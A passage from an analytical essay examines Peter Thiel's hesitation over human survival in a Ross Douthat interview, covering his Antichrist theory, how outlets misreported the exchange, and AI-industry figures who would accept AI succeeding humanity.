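Two weeks later he and Wolfe published a second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, in First Things. They argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and hinted at it for decades. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts this, while Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) holds that Thiel misunderstands Benedict. The National Catholic Reporter wrote that Thiel had insinuated that Pope Francis was an Antichrist figure. Thiel and Wolfe call the possibility that Benedict thought so "tempting", but they conclude that he suspected someone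 else and propose Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace.

One of their objections is to Küng's view, as they describe it, that this world is all we have, "and it's up to us to save it". Douthat had made much the same complaint about the builders of a machine god. Thiel therefore recognises a false salvation by human effort in a theologian's offer of world peace, but he has been much slower to recognise one in engineers' offer of endless life.

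Thiel repeated the lectures in Nashville in September and October 2026. Motycka reports in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up* that Thiel still had not named the Antichrist after some six hours over four evenings. On the last night, Thiel called the Catholic Church a dubious ally, according to Hale (2026) in *The Global Capital of Protestantism*, a newsletter that supports Pope Leo.

### Does the theory suit his investments?

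Many critics have noticed that the Antichrist's helpers tend to be people who would limit what Thiel's companies can do. Lichtenberg's Fortune analysis, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026), calls the Antichrist a portrait of "everyone who would constrain his portfolio". Lichtenberg mentions Palantir, which benefits from light oversight of surveillance, and the AI companies close to Thiel. VisuNews's *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (2026) makes the same charge about the Nashville lectures, where Thiel blamed people like Yudkowsky for crippling progress in AI and finance.

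Lichtenberg is wrong about some of the evidence. He says the July essay portrays the Antichrist as a builder of "harmonized regulatory regimes", and he discusses the "legionnaires" as though they were also in it. The essay is about Benedict and Küng and mentions neither. The "legionnaires" come from Thiel's talks in San Francisco. Lichtenberg also writes that Thiel has been developing the theory for nearly a year. But Bradley Onishi, who has studied the earlier talks, told Gazetteer SF for *The Holy Hypocrisy of Peter Thiel's Armageddon* that Thiel presented much the same theory at the Hoover Institution in 2019 and at Oxford in 2023.

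Thiel already had most of these interests in 2019, so the earlier dates don't rule out self-interest. A better defence is that the theory does not suit Palantir very well, because the company sells data analysis to governments and Thiel's Antichrist is a government that watches everyone. If his audiences took him seriously, some would start to worry about Palantir's customers. A convenient belief can also be true, and Lichtenberg himself allows that the theology may be sincere.

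Lichtenberg's stronger complaint is that the theory ends discussion. Nobody can argue about whether an AI rule is well designed if the people proposing it serve the Antichrist. Thiel could answer this with a test that separates a sensible safety rule from a step towards tyranny. But he told his San Francisco audience that he had no "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and that they should think for themselves. His example of drug regulation also suggests that he would count very few safety rules as sensible, if any.

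Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and has known him for almost twenty-five years, makes the friendliest case. He begins by noting that Thiel saw the promise of Facebook and Donald Trump's first campaign early. That is a reason to listen to Thiel, though picking companies well is weak evidence that he interprets Paul well. Lonsdale mainly argues that people need models to think about unfamiliar dangers, and that the Antichrist is a good model of a world state that promises total safety. Using the model doesn't require believing in a beast with ten horns, or even that the Antichrist is a single person. He also repeats Thiel's warning that a restrainer can turn into the thing it was restraining, as the United States would if it came to run the world.

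In Lonsdale's version, the theory is a reasonable warning that frightened people may hand over too much power, and an atheist could accept it. But this version doesn't support Thiel's religious claim that stopping technology interferes with salvation, because that claim requires the Antichrist to be more than a model.

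## What did the hesitation mean, and how was it misreported?

The interview became a joke online almost at once. *What's With All The Memes About Peter Thiel Being The 'Antichrist'?* (2025), an explainer on Know Your Meme, a site that documents memes, reported that the interview got over 180,000 YouTube views in four days. One X user posted a screenshot with a caption about "tricky gotchas", such as whether you hope the human race continues to exist, and it got over 48,000 likes in about two days. Another Know Your Meme entry, *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist Ross Douthat Interview*, reported that an AI-made picture of Thiel taking a selfie with a doctored JD Vance got over 50,000 likes in one day.

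Many of the popular posts had little to do with human survival. One with more than 24,000 likes joked that Thiel had realised he might be the Antichrist. A Reddit clip with over 5,400 upvotes showed Douthat's question about Palantir, and other people made fun of Thiel's flushed face. The figures therefore measure how far the interview spread, not how many people saw or cared about the survival question. One X user who did care wrote that Douthat had spent a decade allied with a "techno-futurist, fascist Right" that was "in no way enthusiastic about the survival of the human race". Over 5,000 people liked the post.

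Nobody seems to have published a timing of the silence itself, as opposed to the whole exchange.

### What the reports changed

The worst omission was in *The real threat of AI is spiritual*, an August 2025 editorial in The Spectator. It quoted Thiel as far as "so many questions implicit in this", stopped just before Douthat asked again and Thiel answered "Yes", and then described him as "unsure whether humans are worth preserving at all". It also left out Douthat's interruptions, so Thiel's broken phrases read like one rambling speech.

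The editorial also said that Thiel and other investors expect machines to out-think people, perhaps within a decade, and see merging with AI as humanity's best chance. That is hard to reconcile with the interview, where Thiel compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s and said he would rather keep his body than become a computer program.

Know Your Meme made a different mistake. Both of its pages report that when Douthat asked Thiel whether he hoped the human race would survive, Thiel said he wasn't "opposed to that". The Times transcript has no such reply. The invented answer is much less enthusiastic than the "Yes" he gave, and anyone who trusted the site would think he never answered plainly.

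The explainer also puts the survival question after the one about Palantir, but it came about ten minutes earlier. Douthat's chapter list starts the part on the future of the human race at 35:23, and Know Your Meme itself times the Palantir question at 45:46. The survival question arose directly from Douthat's remarks about successor species, but the explainer's order makes it look like a follow-up to Thiel's denial that he was helping the Antichrist.

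Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive* and Heer's article in The Nation did include Thiel's "Yes". The Complex headline is still slightly misleading, because Thiel mostly stumbled over Douthat's first wording, about what Thiel would prefer, rather than over "should".

The transcript of Onishi's podcast mistakenly has Thiel saying "Yes" just before "I don't know", where the Times has "Well", an error in his favour. But the same transcript also attributes one of Douthat's lines to Thiel, so it is poor evidence that he agreed straight away.

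### Contempt, detachment or faith in progress

Heer prints the full exchange and still concludes that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are "sick of the human species". He thinks they got the politics they wanted, found that it did not end the stagnation, and now hope to secede from humanity. His evidence is mostly a list of Thiel's interests, including cryonics, Mars, AI and seasteading (building independent settlements at sea). He also mentions Thiel's allusion to *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, Robert Heinlein's novel about lunar colonists who rebel against Earth.

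These interests suggest that Thiel wants to get away from governments and from death, but a person can want both without despising other people. Alexander Stern points out in Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, that Thiel also complained in the interview about how few millennials dream of living forever. Someone who found humanity contemptible would have little reason to complain about that. Some of Heer's other evidence, such as Jeff Bezos's wedding in Venice, isn't about Thiel at all. Thiel could have said "Yes" only to avoid trouble, but then the case for contempt needs evidence from outside the exchange, and Heer offers little.

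Mike Brock, a former technology executive, was disturbed because he found Thiel thoughtful and articulate. In Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love*, he writes that Thiel paused because he was "genuinely weighing the intellectual merits of human extinction". In Brock's view, Thiel did this because he "loves ideas more than people". His best evidence is how Thiel talked about supporting Donald Trump in 2016. Thiel recalled thinking that Trump had an even chance of winning, and that nobody would be mad at him if Trump lost. Thiel sounds as detached about a national election there as he does about the survival of humanity when he replies, "There's so many questions implicit in this".

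But someone might also say it while trying to work out what the question meant. Brock can't know which Thiel was doing, and he leaves out the "Yes" that came a few seconds later. If Thiel did consider extinction, he rejected it quickly. An anonymous reader commented under the article that some people cannot turn this kind of thinking off, so they can only be honest about it or pretend to be typical. The comment has some merit, because a guest who cared mainly about looking good would have said yes immediately.

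Stern attributes the hesitation to a "particularly zealous faith in progress" and rules out "genocidal psychopathy". In Stern's view, Thiel doesn't want humanity to end, but wants people to transcend the human form and its physical limits, and above all to stop dying. This reading fits what Thiel said next better than the other two do. After his "Yes", he asked for radical solutions as well, presenting survival and transformation as things he wants together.

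Stern does not admire Thiel, and by the end of his article his view is closer to Heer's. He writes that for investors like Thiel, humanity "must make way for technology" so that the human condition can be solved. This goes further than his own account of the interview, in which Thiel wants people to change but still wants them to exist. Stern's reading also explains why Thiel would want to qualify his answer, but not why he didn't say "Yes, but" the first time.

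### A habit of speech

Thiel may have hesitated simply because he often speaks that way. Onishi, who has followed his talks closely, says Thiel does "a lot of hemming and hawing" and uses many filler words. In the Douthat interview, Thiel also falters when discussing Trump's first term and God's control of history. Know Your Meme describes his reply about Palantir as slow and stammering too.

Even "I don't know", which The Spectator quoted as if it were a confession, is one of Thiel's fillers. In the part of his long answer right after the survival question that Torres quotes, Thiel says it twice while explaining what cross-dressing and sex-change surgery are, which he obviously knew. His unfinished "I would" also sounds like the start of agreement, since Douthat had just said "I think you would prefer".

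Onishi does not think the habit excuses Thiel. "But this is bad," he says, adding that Thiel seemed far more at ease discussing the Antichrist than human survival. Patheos' *Peter Thiel and Antichrist* also weakens the excuse, reporting an attendee's account that Thiel answered questions "with little hesitation" at his lectures on the end times. But Thiel had been giving talks on the Antichrist for years, and most people speak more smoothly about a subject they have rehearsed, whereas nobody expects to be asked whether humanity should go on existing or prepares an answer.

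Thiel was probably working toward a qualified yes, of the kind Stern suggests, and stumbled because he often speaks badly when he is unprepared for a question. That habit alone would explain the "Uh" and the false starts, but not his remark about implicit questions, which has a definite meaning and suggests that something in Douthat's wording bothered him.

Thiel doesn't appear to have explained the hesitation in public. Douthat discussed the interview with the conservative writer Jonah Goldberg two weeks later, on 10 July. The show notes for *Apocalypse Now* (Goldberg, 2025) mention Thiel, the Antichrist and "performative apocalypticism", but not the pause. Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist, replied to the interview within a week and did not discuss the pause either. In *AI #123*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety as thezvi, listed Thiel in his round-up of the week's audio. It is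 hard to find an AI safety researcher who has discussed the pause at length.

### Would immortal people still be the human race?

One thing that may have bothered Thiel is the word "endure", which is ambiguous for anybody who hopes for an immortal body.

If everyone took a treatment that stopped ageing, the same individuals would still be alive, and most people would say that the human race had endured. But Thiel told Douthat that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, their minds and their whole bodies. If people kept doing that for ten thousand years, those alive at the end might have almost nothing in common with us except an unbroken history. They would count as the human race if that means everyone who descends from us, but perhaps not if it means creatures with our kind of body and mind.

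The American Scholar raises the same difficulty about Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes that trillions of years lie ahead "of us". It questions the word "us". Bodies that need oxygen, water and food will never reach other galaxies, it argues, so the beings who get there would have to be very different from the people now making the plans.

Christians have a version of this problem and don't usually find it troubling. They expect to rise with imperishable bodies and still be human. Thiel, who likes to compare Christian and transhumanist hopes, could say that people whose bodies technology had made immortal would still be human too. Cannon would extend the point to uploading. He says that even most transhumanists who value it expect uploaded minds to have bodies of some kind and to live in the same world as everyone else.

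Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want independent AIs to displace humanity from people who want to become posthuman themselves. Torres counts most of the second group as favouring extinction too, because the biological species would die out either way. Some in that group say that ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres calls this implausible, since ordinary people would be of no use to far cleverer beings and would still take up resources those beings wanted.

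That is a real worry for anyone who turned down the changes. But it assumes that powerful beings get rid of whatever they have no use for, and people don't always do that. It also doesn't apply if everybody changes, because then nobody pushes anyone aside, and the disagreement is about whether to call the result extinction.

Torres wrote in 2025 that transhumanists like Thiel "apparently" want a new species to take over and rule the world. Thiel talked about changing people and said nothing about a species or ruling. In the same article, Torres grants that Thiel, as far as Torres can tell, does not endorse replacing people with separate AIs.

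The ambiguity of Douthat's question gave Thiel a fair reason to find it difficult, especially as Douthat had just been talking about mergers of mind and machine. But it only partly excuses his hesitation, because "Should the human race survive?" is ambiguous in the same way and he answered that.

### People who would welcome a successor

Douthat had reason to ask his question, because some people in the AI industry do not take human survival for granted. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price about people Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". The most eminent is Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Sutton told Price that humans are not sacred. He said "I think it would be OK" for them to give way if they were really holding the universe back from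 being the best it could be.

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, goes further and thinks the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. Torres reports that Faggella hosted a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, the month of Thiel's interview. Not every speaker at such events agrees. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens at an invitation-only symposium on the same theme, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing".

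The headline of Landymore's article makes the group sound larger than it is. Price's essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes their view as "a niche position in the AI world". Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that the few people who hold the belief have great influence. Sutton's influence is mainly intellectual, since he does not run a large AI company, but Google co-founder Larry Page did. The physicist Max Tegmark says Page argued at a party in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

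A more recent case shows how easily people can disagree about what such remarks mean. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one, so Musk was describing humanity as the thing that gets AI running. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that the post had over five million views. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk did not say that people should disappear, but a bootloader has nothing left to do once the main program is running, so Marcus's alarm is understandable.

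Sutton and Faggella have readily told reporters why humanity might not need to survive. Thiel said nothing like this to Douthat, though he hesitated before saying that he wanted humanity to survive.

### A sign of wider doubt?

In 2026, Comment used the exchange to introduce an issue devoted to doubts about being human. Its editorial calls Thiel's hesitation "the pause heard round the world" and treats it as "a cultural tell" from the people who build the tools of daily life. It asks what else such people have begun to doubt if they need a caveat before they can affirm a human future.

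The editorial borrows from *The Revolt Against Humanity*, a book by the critic Adam Kirsch about people who think humanity's reign may be ending and would welcome that. Comment calls this outlook "the anti-human", meaning the idea that dependence, weakness and death are defects to correct, when people might instead learn to bear them. The term doesn't imply hatred of people. The editorial finds this idea in environmental thought and academic philosophy as well as in technology, and connects it with countries that offer assisted death as an answer to suffering.

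Thiel has said for years that he regards death as a defect, so he fits that description quite well. But he would fit it just as well if he had answered Douthat instantly, so the pause adds little. One man's hesitation is also weak evidence about a whole culture. A Christian magazine has to be careful here too, because Christians also call death an enemy and hope for a life without it.

Comment's main concern is what it calls a "turn to the normative", from asking whether humanity will survive to asking whether it should. Douthat, not Thiel, made that turn in this exchange, and only when Thiel could not get his answer out.
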